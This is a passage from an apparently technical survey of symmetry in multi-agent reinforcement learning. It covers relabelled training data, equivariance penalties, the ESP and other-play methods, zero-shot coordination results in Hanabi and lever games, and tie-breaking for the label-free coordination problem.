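For example, suppose A and B are interchangeable and the policy plays A 90% of the time and B 10%. After swapping, 90% of the copies show B. Before any update, the corrected ratio gives each copy of B a weight of $0.1/0.9 \approx 0.11$ and each copy of A a weight of $0.9/0.1 = 9$, so B counts for 10% of the total and A for 90%, as in the policy. The uncorrected ratio divides by $\pi_{\text{old}}(\phi(a) \mid \phi(s))$, so it gives every copy a weight of 1 and counts B as 90% of play. It also becomes unstable when that denominator is tiny. When Mittal and colleagues tested both versions on balancing a pole on a cart, the uncorrected one destabilised training, while the corrected one converged in all five runs.

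Yu and colleagues object to the ratio that Mittal and colleagues recommend, because it can become arbitrarily large and each additional agent adds variance. The weight of 9 in the example illustrates this. The correction makes the weights right on average, but a few rare copies can still dominate an update. Both problems shrink as the policy comes to treat A and B alike.

Mittal and colleagues also leave out a factor for how often each policy visits each state. They found this harmless when small initial network weights made the starting policy nearly symmetric, but larger initial weights lowered returns. For a team with a settled convention, $\phi(\pi)$ can be very different from $\pi$. Relabelled copies are therefore least reliable for an on-policy learner when they contain a new convention. The wrapper avoids this problem because the current policy chooses every action.

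### Penalising different answers to equivalent situations

A program can also add a term to the loss that grows when a policy responds differently to equivalent situations. For a policy that outputs an action $\pi(s)$, Mittal and colleagues write the penalty as

$$w \,\lVert \phi(\pi(s)) - \pi(\phi(s)) \rVert^2$$

where $w$ sets its strength. The penalty does not involve rewards, so it raises no question about whether a recorded reward still holds. For policies that output probabilities, Yu and colleagues penalise the difference between the two probability distributions instead. They also penalise the critic for giving equivalent situations different values.

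How well the penalty works compared with relabelled data seems to depend on the task. In four robot tasks, Mittal and colleagues got higher returns from relabelled data than from the penalty, and combining the two did not reliably help. For a four-legged robot climbing a box, relabelled data raised the return from 15.5 to 17.5 and cut the gap between equivalent goals, such as boxes in front and behind, from 1.02 to 0.12. They attribute the difference to the penalty pulling two outputs together regardless of which earned more, whereas relabelled data include the rewards. For teams of agents, Yu and colleagues found that each technique helped and that combining them worked best. For single robots, *Reflex* (Zhen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) steadily reduces the penalty to zero over training, which worked better than keeping its strength constant.

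Zhen and colleagues prove that a single-agent problem with symmetries always has an optimal policy that respects them, so the penalty does not rule out the best result. This is not guaranteed in cooperative games where players decide separately. In the three-option game, a policy must play A and B equally often to avoid the penalty. The best such policy for two independent players is to choose C every time, which earns 1, whereas a team that always plays A earns 2. The penalty therefore discourages conventions, which helps when playing with strangers but can lower the self-play score. Yu and colleagues extend their method to Dec-POMDPs by including in the definition a requirement that policies act alike after equivalent histories, which a team that always plays A does not meet.

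### Less data or unfamiliar behaviour

Relabelled data can have two benefits. The proof that a team keeps its return showed that $\Pr_{\phi(\pi)}(\phi(h)) = \Pr_\pi(h)$, so a relabelled record of $\pi$ is a genuine record of $\phi(\pi)$. If the team breaks no symmetry, $\phi(\pi)$ is the same policy as $\pi$. The copies then add examples of behaviour already in the data, and the agents learn that behaviour from fewer games.

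*Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this saving for single-agent problems. It groups equivalent state-action pairs and measures the size of the learning problem by the number of groups, so the saving grows with the redundancy in the environment. A Hanabi situation in which all five colours play different roles has 120 equivalent versions, so colour symmetry can reduce the problem by at most a factor of 120. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) argues that augmentation can make an agent symmetric even if its dataset is not, and tests this on a reaching task with data from a single context.

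If a team's conventions break symmetries, the symmetry-equivalent copies of its experience contain conventions that were never in the original data. For example, a Hanabi team that gives red and blue hints different meanings, and treats the other three colors alike, has 20 distinct copies, so records of one team become records of 20. These added conventions matter for coordinating with strangers, and measuring their benefit requires testing with strangers, because a learning curve for a team playing with itself doesn't capture it.

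### ESP and the gain in sample efficiency

Yu and colleagues' ESP ("exploiting symmetry prior") is an early multi-agent learning method that combines relabelled data with a penalty. It stores rotated or reflected copies of each new trajectory alongside the original and adds the penalty when it updates the networks. They added ESP to three standard learners: MAPPO and the off-policy methods MADDPG and QMIX. In the predator-prey task, three agents chase a target. In cooperative navigation, three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. The table gives average rewards over ten random seeds, and higher is better.

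| Task and learner | Plain, 500,000 steps | With ESP, 500,000 steps | Plain, 3 million steps | With ESP, 3 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey, MADDPG | 56.8 | 80.7 | 85.4 | 87.1 |
| Predator-prey, QMIX | 38.9 | 60.0 | 48.8 | 57.8 |
| Predator-prey, MAPPO | 28.4 | 45.2 | 32.5 | 59.5 |
| Navigation, MADDPG | −145.2 | −132.2 | −122.6 | −112.2 |
| Navigation, QMIX | −154.2 | −140.1 | −124.7 | −113.8 |
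| Navigation, MAPPO | −132.7 | −122.3 | −127.0 | −110.2 |

In three of the six rows, the ESP version scored higher after 500,000 steps than the plain version did after 3 million. On predator-prey, ESP helped MADDPG almost entirely by speeding up learning, since the two versions' final scores were within the margin of error. The benefit was smaller in the navigation task with four agents, where ESP raised MAPPO's final score by about 5 points, compared with about 17 with three agents.

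In a harder simulated task, eight wheeled robots had to cross a square to the opposite side. Only MAPPO learned a useful policy, and ESP raised its final score from 140.6 to 170.9. In tests with physical robots, two robots were less than 5 centimetres apart in 5.8% of time steps without ESP and 2.2% with it.

Most of the gain from relabelled data came from the first extra rotation. Adding a second and third helped slightly, while combining a rotation with a reflection helped more. Yu and colleagues tested teams on the tasks they had trained for and did not mix members of separately trained teams. Their results are therefore evidence that relabelling helps teams learn from less data, but not that it helps them cope with unfamiliar conventions.

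### Stretching multi-agent data since ESP

*MASkillBlender* (Hu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) generates extra experience by exchanging identical humanoid robots instead of rotating the scene. The simulated robots learn with MAPPO to carry a box, push a box or walk to assigned places. Hu, Hong and colleagues trained twice per task and tested the best policy in 50 trials. Without the extra experience, success fell from 100% to 6% for carrying, from 86% to 76% for pushing and from 100% to 86% for walking. The drop for carrying is less extreme than it looks, because a trial counts as a success only if the box ends up within a fixed distance of its target. The average return for carrying fell by about a third.

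These robots all use the same policy, so exchanging them does not change the probability of a joint action, and the problem with PPO's ratio disappears. Hu, Hong and colleagues prove that each copy gives exactly the same policy gradient as the original, so the copies cannot improve the policy directly. The improvement most likely comes from the critic, which takes the whole state as input and has to learn that the order of the robots does not matter. The copies also contain no new conventions, because the robots already share a policy.

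*Equivariant Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Multimodal Vehicle-to-Infrastructure Systems* (Bou Chaaya and Bennis, 2026) reports smaller gains from relabelled data. Its agents are roadside radio stations that choose which way to point their beams at passing vehicles, and a quarter-turn of the layout rearranges the best beams. Relabelled data raised the final data rate by about 4% and shortened training by around 300 rounds with 256 beams per station, but gave almost no gain with eight vehicles per station. A network with the symmetry built in did better in both cases.

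Bou Chaaya and Bennis also tilted the roads so that the symmetry was only approximate. Beyond 5 degrees, ordinary training outperformed training with relabelled data, and beyond 15 degrees, relabelling reduced the data rate by about 13%. A slightly wrong mapping produces inaccurate records of the game, and adding more copies does not correct the error.

Relabelling can also produce more training data from expert demonstrations, which are hard to collect for teams of robots. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations and then trains a policy to maximise it. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tian, Qi and colleagues, 2025) applies the four rotations and four reflections of a square to both the expert's trajectories and the learner's. A second network learns to distinguish the expert's trajectories from the learner's, and its output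 serves as the reward.

Tian and colleagues prove that the copies never raise the upper bound on the error in the inferred reward. In simulations with ten agents, relabelling improved results at every number of demonstrations they tried, from 100 to 700 for gathering in one place and from 500 to 2,000 for chasing prey. On physical robots, it cut the total distance travelled by 13% for gathering (from 668.6 to 580.8) and by 17% for the chase (from 1,237.7 to 1,023.8).

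Their proof assumes that the expert acts alike in equivalent situations, but a team with an arbitrary convention does not. If the demonstrators are robots that always swerve left when they meet head-on, mirroring their data produces valid records of robots that always swerve right. The combined data contains both conventions equally often, so two learners that imitate it and choose independently would do no better than robots from separate training runs.

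## Other-play: training with a relabelled partner

Robots that imitate both a swerve to the right and its mirror image have more data but no way to settle on a side, so they still crash half the time. Hu and colleagues change the training goal instead of the data. In their method, other-play, an agent trains with a partner that follows the team's own policy under a random relabelling of the game. A robot that always swerves right avoids half of these partners and crashes into the rest. Slowing down works with all of them because its mirror image is also slowing down, so training now favours it.

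### The objective

Self-play looks for the joint policy with the highest return $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. Other-play looks for the one with the highest value of

$$J_{OP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big]$$

where $\phi$ is equally likely to be any of the game's equivalence mappings $\Phi$. The partner is the agent's own teammate in different labels, so the method needs no population of other agents. It does need the designer to supply $\Phi$.

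The three-option game shows the effect on learning. Suppose each player chooses C with probability $c$ and divides the rest between A and B in any way. If at least one player chooses C, the team earns 1. If neither does, the random swap of A and B makes a match (worth 2) and a clash (worth −2) equally likely, so the team earns 0 on average. The objective is therefore

$$J_{OP} = 1 - (1-c)^2$$

In self-play, a team that plays C raises its return from 1 to $1 + m^2$ by moving a small share $m$ of its play to A. Under other-play, the same move lowers its return to $1 - m^2$, so the team has an incentive to move back towards C.

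### Why this equals play between two mixtures

The formula relabels only the second player, but Hu and colleagues prove that relabelling both players independently gives the same value. Let $\pi^i_\Phi$ be the policy of a player who draws a mapping uniformly at random at the start of an episode and follows the copy of $\pi^i$ relabelled by that mapping until the end. Then $J_{OP}(\pi) = J(\pi^1_\Phi, \pi^2_\Phi)$. The proof has four steps.

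1. Take any mapping $\psi$ and apply it to both players. Relabelling the whole team never changes its return, so $J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)) = J(\psi(\pi^1), \psi(\phi(\pi^2)))$.
2. This holds for every $\psi$, so it also holds on average when $\psi$ is random:

$$J_{OP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\psi, \phi}\big[J(\psi(\pi^1), \psi(\phi(\pi^2)))\big]$$

3. Hold $\psi$ fixed and let $\phi$ run through $\Phi$. Because the mappings form a group, the combined mapping "first $\phi$, then $\psi$" also runs through $\Phi$, hitting each member once. Call it $\chi$. Whatever $\psi$ is, $\chi$ is equally likely to be any mapping, so the two are independent:

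$$J_{OP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\psi, \chi}\big[J(\psi(\pi^1), \chi(\pi^2))\big]$$

4. The right-hand side is the average return when each player draws its own copy at the start and keeps it, which is $J(\pi^1_\Phi, \pi^2_\Phi)$.

Hu and colleagues treat the last step as immediate. Treutlein and colleagues prove it in full by showing that a player who draws a policy at the start of an episode behaves exactly like a player with one ordinary random policy. That policy can be written as

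$$\pi^i_\Phi(a \mid \tau) = \sum_{\phi \in \Phi} w_\phi(\tau)\, \phi(\pi^i)(a \mid \tau)$$

where the weight $w_\phi(\tau)$ is the probability that the player is following copy $\phi$, given the actions it has already taken. At the start all weights are equal. If the copies use different colours as the signal for "play your newest card", a player who has just given that signal with a red hint puts all its weight on the copies that use red. It therefore stays consistent for the rest of the episode, which it would not do if it drew a new copy at every step.

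The result also shows what other-play can achieve at best. Relabelling the mixture $\pi_\Phi$ only reorders its copies, so every mapping leaves it unchanged. In the usual term, it is equivariant. The other-play value of any policy is thus the return of some equivariant policy. Conversely, an equivariant policy is identical to all its copies, so its other-play value equals its ordinary return. Putting the two together,

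$$\max_\pi J_{OP}(\pi) = \max_{\pi\ \text{equivariant}} J(\pi)$$

Other-play therefore gives up whatever a team could gain by breaking symmetries. In the three-option game, this lowers the return from 2 to 1.

Hu and colleagues also use the result to argue that designers should agree on other-play. If the designers share no labels, nothing distinguishes one relabelled copy of a policy from another, so a learning rule must produce all of them equally often. Two designers who use the same rule then earn $J(\pi_\Phi)$ for some $\pi$, and other-play finds the $\pi$ that maximizes this. Hu and colleagues conclude that neither designer gains by switching to another rule. The argument assumes that the best policy is unique up to relabelling, which Treutlein and colleagues show can be false.

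### Training with separate labels

To train on this objective, a program gives each agent its own wrapper, a layer of code that translates between the agent's labels and the game's. At the start of every episode, the program independently draws a mapping for each agent, with every mapping equally likely.

Hu and colleagues compare this to domain randomisation, in which a designer varies an irrelevant feature of a simulator, such as the camera angle, so that the trained model learns to ignore it. In other-play, however, the two agents see different versions during the same episode. If both had the same relabelling, the method would have no effect, because the team would earn the same return and its private code would still work.

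The proof above shows that relabelling one of two players is enough. This applies in principle to the 2020 Hanabi agents, and *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) implements other-play by permuting the colours one player sees for the whole game. For larger teams, Forkel and colleagues write the objective with a separate mapping for every agent.

Any self-play learner can train in the relabelled game, because for the learner it is an ordinary cooperative game. This no longer holds in the broader version by Treutlein and colleagues, where a mapping may also swap the players. The best policy may then have to choose at random, which an ordinary cooperative game never requires, so they train with a policy-gradient method that adjusts action probabilities directly.

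Relabelling leaves the literal content of a message intact. If Alice tells Bob that his first card is red, and Bob's mapping turns red into green, Bob learns that the card is green. He also sees the red stack as green, so he can still work out whether the card fits on that stack.

A code that depends on specific colours fails under other-play. Suppose a red hint means "play your newest card", a blue hint means "discard your oldest", and the other colours mean nothing special. When Alice hints red, the random relabelling makes Bob see each of the five colours with probability one fifth. He plays his newest card one time in five, discards his oldest one time in five, and otherwise does neither. The team loses lives and useful cards, with no gain from the code to offset these losses.

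Under other-play, only the colour names themselves stop being useful as signals. Bob's mapping relabels the stacks as well as the hints, so a rule such as "a hint about the colour with the tallest stack means discard" still works, as long as one stack is taller than all the others.

### The ten-lever game

Hu and colleagues introduce other-play with the ten-lever game, in which two strangers score only if they pull the same lever. In the first version, a match on any lever scores 1. The players have no reason to prefer any lever, so they match one time in ten and score 0.1 on average.

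In the second version one lever pays only 0.9, so self-play never chooses it. The mappings in $\Phi$ shuffle the nine equal levers and leave the tenth alone. If both players pull the 0.9 lever with probability $q$, shuffling spreads the rest of their choices evenly over the nine, and

$$J_{OP} = 0.9\,q^2 + \frac{(1-q)^2}{9}$$

Teams that always pull the 0.9 lever get 0.9, the highest possible value, while teams that never pull it get $1/9 \approx 0.11$, even if they have agreed on another lever. Hu and colleagues ran both methods with 30 random seeds. Self-play agents reached 1.0 in training but failed with partners from other runs, while other-play agents scored 0.9 both in training and with partners from other runs.

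Training on this formula can also lead to a poor solution. If the partner pulls the 0.9 lever with probability $q$, pulling it earns $0.9q$ and pulling any other earns $(1-q)/9$, so the 0.9 lever is better only if $q$ is above about 11%. Two agents that start by pulling all ten levers equally often are at 10%. A learner that follows its immediate gain from there moves towards the other nine levers and can get stuck at an expected payoff of 0.11. The agents in the 2020 experiment did reach the 0.9 lever, but the objective alone does not guarantee that a learner will find its maximum. The three-option game does not have this problem, since choosing C more often always raises the other-play value unless the partner already chooses it every time.

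In the version with ten equal levers, always pulling lever 3 has the same other-play value as pulling a lever at random, 0.1, because the relabelling randomises the lever anyway. Other-play therefore removes the benefit of an arbitrary preference, but the agents it produces may still have one.

### Hanabi in 2020

For two-player Hanabi, Hu and colleagues used the 120 colour permutations as $\Phi$. They added other-play to the simplified action decoder (SAD), which was then the strongest reinforcement learner for the game. They also tested a version of SAD whose network learns, as an auxiliary task, to predict whether a card is playable, discardable or unknown.

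Each of four methods produced 12 models, using four network designs with three seeds each. Every model then played 10,000 games with each model trained by the same method. Teams kept their points after a third error.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
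| SAD with auxiliary task and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Relabelling raised cross-play scores by nearly 13 points on plain SAD and by more than 4 with the auxiliary task. Self-play scores barely changed, staying near 24 for all four methods. In Hanabi, strategies that treat all colours alike are therefore about as good as strategies with colour codes, whereas in the three-option game symmetric strategies scored much worse. Forkel and colleagues report that cross-play scores for two-player Hanabi have since risen above 24.

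The auxiliary task alone did better than other-play alone, although it involves no relabelling. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the task encouraging agents to act on what they know about their cards. That discourages private codes of every kind, while relabelling targets only those that depend on colour.

The worst model's average score follows from the last column. Twelve models make 132 pairings, counting who moves first, and each model takes part in 22 of them. Removing the worst model raises the average from 15.32 to 18.28, so that model must have averaged about 0.5 points with the other eleven. The worst model with only the auxiliary task did equally badly. With both techniques, even the worst model averaged about 20.

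A single odd model can therefore move these averages a lot, a weakness of the usual scoring that Wolski and colleagues also point out. Among the models with other-play but no auxiliary task, those with the simplest network played almost perfectly together. As the networks grew larger and more complicated, the models' strategies diverged and cross-play scores fell.

### The conventions that changed

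To see what the agents had learned, Hu and colleagues recorded 1,000 self-play games per agent and counted how often each action followed each of the partner's actions. One plain SAD agent hinted the fifth colour to ask its partner to discard the first card, while a separately trained SAD agent took the same hint as a request to play the second card.

Such codes were common in self-play agents. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an earlier Hanabi agent that often hinted red or yellow to show that the partner's newest card was playable. If a partner uses the same code with two colours chosen at random, a red hint has its intended meaning only two times in five.

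Agents trained with other-play on plain SAD mostly used colour hints to tell the partner to keep a card, or to add detail to a rank hint that followed. Hu and colleagues note that experienced players do not usually play this way but that the style is easy to understand. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, other-play agents tend to hint the rank of a playable card, and the partner often plays that card safely without knowing its colour.

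The shift to ranks makes sense because the training permutes colours but cannot permute ranks. A hint of "two" arrives as "two", so partners can agree on meanings for rank hints but not for colour names. In that paper, training a partner that relied on colour hints required an added reward of 0.25 for every colour hint it gave.

Agents can score well in cross-play even if their colour conventions conflict. Hu and colleagues also trained two separate populations of four agents, in which every agent played with all the others in its population. Agents from different populations scored about 20 together, compared with roughly 23.5 for agents from the same population. The two populations used colour hints in conflicting ways, and scored well together only because they seldom gave any. The models in this test varied less than the 12 in the main experiment, so the scores from the two experiments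 are not directly comparable.

### The convention that survived

Other-play left one convention in place. The best SAD agent trained with other-play scored lowest with a partner that used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". That partner is very likely the model that averaged half a point with the others. If a teammate hints a colour to mean "keep this card", an agent with this convention plays its fifth card instead, and playing three unplayable cards this way ends the game.

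Colour permutations leave this rule unchanged. Suppose $\phi$ turns red into green. The original policy plays the fifth card after a red hint, so the relabelled policy plays it after a green hint, as the original also does. The same holds for every colour and every permutation, so $\phi(\pi) = \pi$ and the equivalence class contains a single policy. Training therefore never pairs the policy with a partner that responds to the hint differently.

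The arbitrary part of the convention is the number five. "Play your second card" would work as well in principle, but no relabelling turns one rule into the other, because swapping positions in the hand is not an equivalence mapping. For example, if a player holding V, W, X, Y and Z in that order plays V and draws N, the remaining cards move up and N joins at the end, giving W, X, Y, Z, N.

Swapping the first two positions throughout changes the starting hand to W, V, X, Y, Z. The player now plays V from the second position, which again gives W, X, Y, Z, N. If the swap were valid, the result would be the swapped version of the first outcome, X, W, Y, Z, N. Positions record the order in which cards arrived, so unlike colours, they are not interchangeable labels.

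*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) credits other-play with removing "symmetry-dependent conventions", but a rule can rest purely on agreement without depending on any symmetry of the game. For example, "a colour hint means play card $k$" gives five possible rules, one for each position, and each treats all colours alike. Other-play does not remove these rules, or codes based on rank, such as hinting rank 1 to mean "play your first card" and rank 2 to mean "play your second". Separate training runs can settle on different rules of this kind, and other-play provides no way to choose between them when they are equally good.

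### Agreeing before the evidence

*Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues, 2026) applies other-play outside games, to simulate how opinions spread through social networks of up to 1,000 agents. At the start of an episode, the program picks a hidden truth, 0 or 1, and some agents receive a noisy private signal about it. At each of 20 steps, every agent guesses 0 or 1, or abstains, and then sees its neighbours' latest guesses. The reward mixes accuracy with conformity, in proportions the researchers vary.

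With ordinary training, the whole population could learn to open with the same guess and collect the conformity reward before anyone has seen a neighbour's opinion. People who meet a new question have no such prior agreement, so the simulation would be unrealistic.

The symmetry that prevents it swaps 0 and 1 in the truth, the private signals and the guesses. At the start of every episode, each agent randomly gets either the original or the swapped labels. An agent that always opens with "1" in its own labels is then equally likely to guess 0 or 1 in the actual game. Matching a neighbour gives a reward of 0.1 and clashing gives −0.2, so an opening guess without evidence earns −0.05 on average against a neighbour who also guesses, compared with 0 for abstaining. Agents can still agree, but only after seeing each other's guesses over several rounds.

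These agents have separate rewards, so each maximises its own expected return when every agent, including itself, plays under an independent relabelling. Seier and colleagues keep the random relabelling during evaluation, because relabelling only during training can let unintended conventions back in. With ten equal levers, for example, a leftover preference for one label doesn't reduce returns while the labels are random, but it becomes a shared opening guess once all the agents see the same labels.

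When the reward depends on conformity alone, a convention survives here too. Agents learn to anchor on their private signals, guessing either what the signal suggests or the opposite. Both rules earn the same reward, and swapping 0 and 1 in both signals and guesses leaves each rule unchanged. In this case, however, another relabelling does separate them. Because accuracy is not rewarded, swapping the truth and the signals but not the guesses also leaves the game unchanged, and it turns one rule into the other. Seier and colleagues more simply removed the private signals whenever conformity was the only reward.

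## When other-play leaves several incompatible answers

Treutlein and colleagues argue that several policies can share the highest other-play value and still fail when paired with each other. The objective doesn't favour any of the tied equivalence classes, so separate training runs can end in different ones, as with the Hanabi rules that link a colour hint to different card positions. This challenges the expectation that led Hu and colleagues to recommend other-play, that every designer who uses it would find the same best policy, up to relabelling.

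### The label-free coordination game

Hu and colleagues argued informally about designers who share no labels. To check the argument, Treutlein and colleagues turned that condition into a game, the label-free coordination game. Its players are the designers, one for each agent in an underlying problem $D$. Each designer chooses a learning algorithm, a procedure that takes in a Dec-POMDP and returns a joint policy.

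1. Each designer receives a copy of $D$ with its own random numbering of players, states, actions and observations.
2. Each designer runs the chosen algorithm on that copy.
3. An isomorphism, drawn at random from all those that fit, translates each joint policy back into the labels of $D$.
4. Designer 1's joint policy supplies player 1, designer 2's supplies player 2, and so on. This mixed team plays $D$ once, and every designer earns its return.

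A copy can look quite different from the original. If $D$ rewards the players for pulling levers with the same number, a copy that reverses the numbering of player 2's levers rewards them for pulling levers with different numbers.

The label-free coordination problem is to find the one algorithm $\sigma$ that maximizes the expected payoff $U^D(\sigma, \dots, \sigma)$ when it is recommended to all designers and they all use it.

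Step 3 brings in the same randomness as other-play, because a random translation back into $D$ is also a random relabelling. Treutlein and colleagues prove that the payoff is the return of a team in which each player follows the randomly relabelled mixture of its designer's policy. All members of a class give the same mixture, so it makes no difference which one a designer trains, but it does matter whether the designers' policies come from the same class.

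### Two levers and two rounds

The smallest example is the two-stage lever game, in which two players each pull one of two levers in each of two rounds. A match earns 1, a mismatch earns −1, and each player sees the other's first pull before the second round. A policy that respects the game's symmetries (swapping the levers, the players or both) pulls each lever half the time in the first round, so the players match in that round half the time.

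Suppose they have matched, and each now repeats its lever with probability $q$. Their expected reward in the second round is

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 - 2q(1-q) = (2q-1)^2$$

This equals 1 if both always repeat or both always switch, and it reaches its minimum of 0 at $q = 1/2$. A pair gains by repeating more often if $q$ starts slightly above one half, and by switching more often if it starts slightly below.

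After a mismatch, exchangeable players must repeat with the same probability $p$, and they match only if exactly one of them repeats. Their expected reward is $-(2p-1)^2$, which is at best 0, when each player tosses a coin. "Repeat after a match" and "switch after a match" therefore have the same return, and no policy has a higher other-play value:

$$\tfrac12(1+1) + \tfrac12(-1+0) = \tfrac12$$

If one player comes from a "repeat" team and the other from a "switch" team, every match in the first round leads to a mismatch in the second:

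$$\tfrac12(1-1) + \tfrac12(-1+0) = -\tfrac12$$

If designers' training runs end in each of the two classes equally often, the designers score 0 on average. Training comes close to this in practice. Of 320 policies that Treutlein and colleagues trained with other-play, 51% fell into one class and 49% into the other, and the average score across separate runs was −0.03.

Treutlein and colleagues prove that, in this game, any algorithm that sometimes produces "repeat" and sometimes "switch" maximises the other-play objective but does not solve the label-free coordination problem. The game is a counterexample to Hu and colleagues' presentation of other-play as the equilibrium with the highest payoff for the designers. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that ties of this kind also contributed to the results in Hanabi, where plain other-play scored over 8 points lower with partners from other runs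 than in self-play. If they are right, better optimisation alone would not close that gap.

Assigning roles to the players solves the problem only if both designers know which agent is player 1. If they do, player 1 can repeat its first lever and player 2 can copy it. The second round is then always a match, so the return is $0 + 1 = 1$. When the players are exchangeable, each agent is equally likely to repeat or to copy. After a match, both roles lead to the same lever. After a mismatch, the agents match only if they hold different roles, which happens half the time, so the return drops to 0.5. The relabelled rule is then the same as "repeat after a match".

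Fixed roles raise the return but leave a tie, because "player 1 copies player 2" and "player 2 copies player 1" both earn 1. If both agents copy, they swap levers after every mismatch and mismatch again, for an average return of 0.

### How the number of levers changes the answer

Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, study the same game with three levers. The extra lever settles both choices. After a match, repeating is the only rule that both players can follow reliably, because switching leaves two levers to choose from. After a mismatch, exactly one lever is unused, and both players can move to it. With a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the best policy returns $\tfrac13 + 1 = \tfrac43$. (The paper's description of the game gives a mismatch −1, but the figure of 4/3 follows from its reward formula, which uses 0. With −1 the return would be 2/3.)

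Even here, the answer is unique only if the players are exchangeable. Muglich and colleagues count six symmetries, one for each ordering of the levers, and keep the players fixed. Under those six, the rule "both pull the lever player 1 pulled first" also returns 4/3, and it conflicts with the unused-lever rule after every mismatch. If relabellings can also exchange the players, the value of the player 1 rule falls to 1 and the unused lever is the only best choice.

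The same reasoning extends to any number of levers. The table assumes exchangeable players.

| Levers | Best rule after a match | Best rule after a mismatch | Do separate runs agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Repeat, or switch | Choose at random | No |
| 3 | Repeat | Pull the unused lever | Yes |
| 4 | Repeat | Choose at random between the two levers already pulled, or between the two unused ones | No |
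| 5 or more | Repeat | Choose at random between the two levers already pulled | Yes |

With four levers, players who mismatch can next choose at random between the two levers already played or between the two unused ones. Either rule gives an even chance of matching if both players follow it, but a player who follows one never matches a player who follows the other. With five or more levers, choosing among the unused ones gives at most one chance in three, so the rules are no longer tied. Whether other-play gives a single answer can thus depend on the number of levers, which has little to do with how hard the game is.

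Muglich and colleagues use a wider set of relabellings than equivalence mappings, but report that even this set fails with two levers. A renaming of the levers applies to both rounds, so it cannot turn "repeat" into "switch".

### Breaking the tie with a shared random network

Treutlein and colleagues fix other-play by adding a tie-breaking function that scores every policy. Each designer finds the policies with the highest other-play value and keeps the one with the highest score. The function must favour a single class, and it must not depend on how a designer's copy of the problem is numbered. For example, a function that rewards correlation between a player's successive pulls would choose "repeat" in the two-lever game.

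They prove that other-play with tie-breaking solves the label-free coordination problem and that its payoff equals the highest other-play value. No shared algorithm can do better, because when all designers use the same one, the average behaviour of their agents is a policy that respects the symmetries, and no such policy has a higher payoff than this value. Tie-breaking reaches it because every designer ends up with a policy from the same class. All designers using tie-breaking is also a Nash equilibrium, so a designer who switches alone to another algorithm gains nothing.

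For their experiments, Treutlein and colleagues needed a function that didn't require anyone to judge which policy is sensible, so they borrowed the idea of a hash function, which assigns a practically unique number to each piece of data.

A designer first trains up to 32 policies with other-play and simulates 2,048 episodes with each, relabelling the agents at random. A program then rewrites every episode in a normal form by numbering the actions in order of first appearance, starting from 0. After a match, a player who pulls lever 2 twice gets the sequence 0, 0, and one who pulls lever 2 and then lever 1 gets 0, 1. A designer whose levers are numbered the other way round gets the same sequences. A neural network with random, untrained weights turns each normal form into a number, and the policy's score is the average over episodes and both orders of the players. All designers must create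 this network from the same random seed.

Treutlein and colleagues tested the method on the two-lever game and on a variant with three levers, three rounds and players who are not exchangeable. In the variant's first two rounds, levers 1 and 2 work as before, and any pull of lever 3 costs the team 1. In the last round, the team earns 1 if player 1 pulls lever 3, whatever player 2 does. Other-play found four incompatible classes of policies in the variant, because the players can repeat or switch after a match, and either player 1 or player 2 can switch to the other's lever after a mismatch. Policies in each class return 2. For each game, the researchers split 320 trained policies into ten groups of 32, one per simulated designer, and repeated the test with 20 seeds for the hash network.

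| Policies each designer chooses from | Two-lever game (best possible 0.5) | Variant with unequal players (best possible 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain other-play) | −0.03 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.90 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 1.96 |
| 32 | 0.50 | 1.97 |

The scores rise with more training runs because a designer can keep a policy from the favoured class only if at least one run has produced it. With two equally common classes, the chance that every run misses the favoured one is a quarter for two runs and 1 in 256 for eight. The variant needs more runs because it has more classes, and the rarest made up only 16% of the policies. Each added run requires a full training, which takes little compute for lever games but not for Hanabi.

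### Why its inventors rejected the solution

Treutlein and colleagues do not think their method solves zero-shot coordination, even though it solves the formal problem. Designers who share the seed of a hash network have agreed on an arbitrary convention in advance, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to exclude. Treutlein and colleagues consider "repeat after a match" the reasonable rule, but only 4 of the 20 hash seeds led to it. With the other 16, all designers agreed on switching and scored just as well. A newcomer who stayed with a lever that had just worked would have failed to coordinate with all 16 of those seeds.

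Sometimes no tie-break is reasonable. In the variant with unequal players, every policy with the highest value picks one player to give way after a mismatch, and the choice of player looks arbitrary. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both players to choose at random again, but that policy returns 1.5 instead of 2, so no optimal solution to the label-free coordination problem could learn it. They conclude that the problem statement is wrong and that further progress on it would lead away from the original aim.

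They acknowledge that tie-breaking may be fine in some settings. A central authority could recommend one function to all designers, or designers might share a natural bias that favours "repeat", such as a preference for simple policies.

The revised statement by Treutlein and colleagues lets designers share only high-level ideas for a learning algorithm. Each designer then implements the algorithm independently and trains an agent on a randomly drawn environment. They concede that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, which makes their statement hard to formalize. They also ask whether another notion of symmetry could remove the need for tie-breaks while still letting players use what they learn about each other during an episode.

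### Competing definitions since 2021

Researchers have not settled on one definition. Wolski and colleagues assume that designers agree on the algorithm but implement it differently, and they vary the code of other-play to imitate independent designers. Forkel and colleagues also want algorithms that produce compatible policies across implementations, particularly across random seeds of one implementation.

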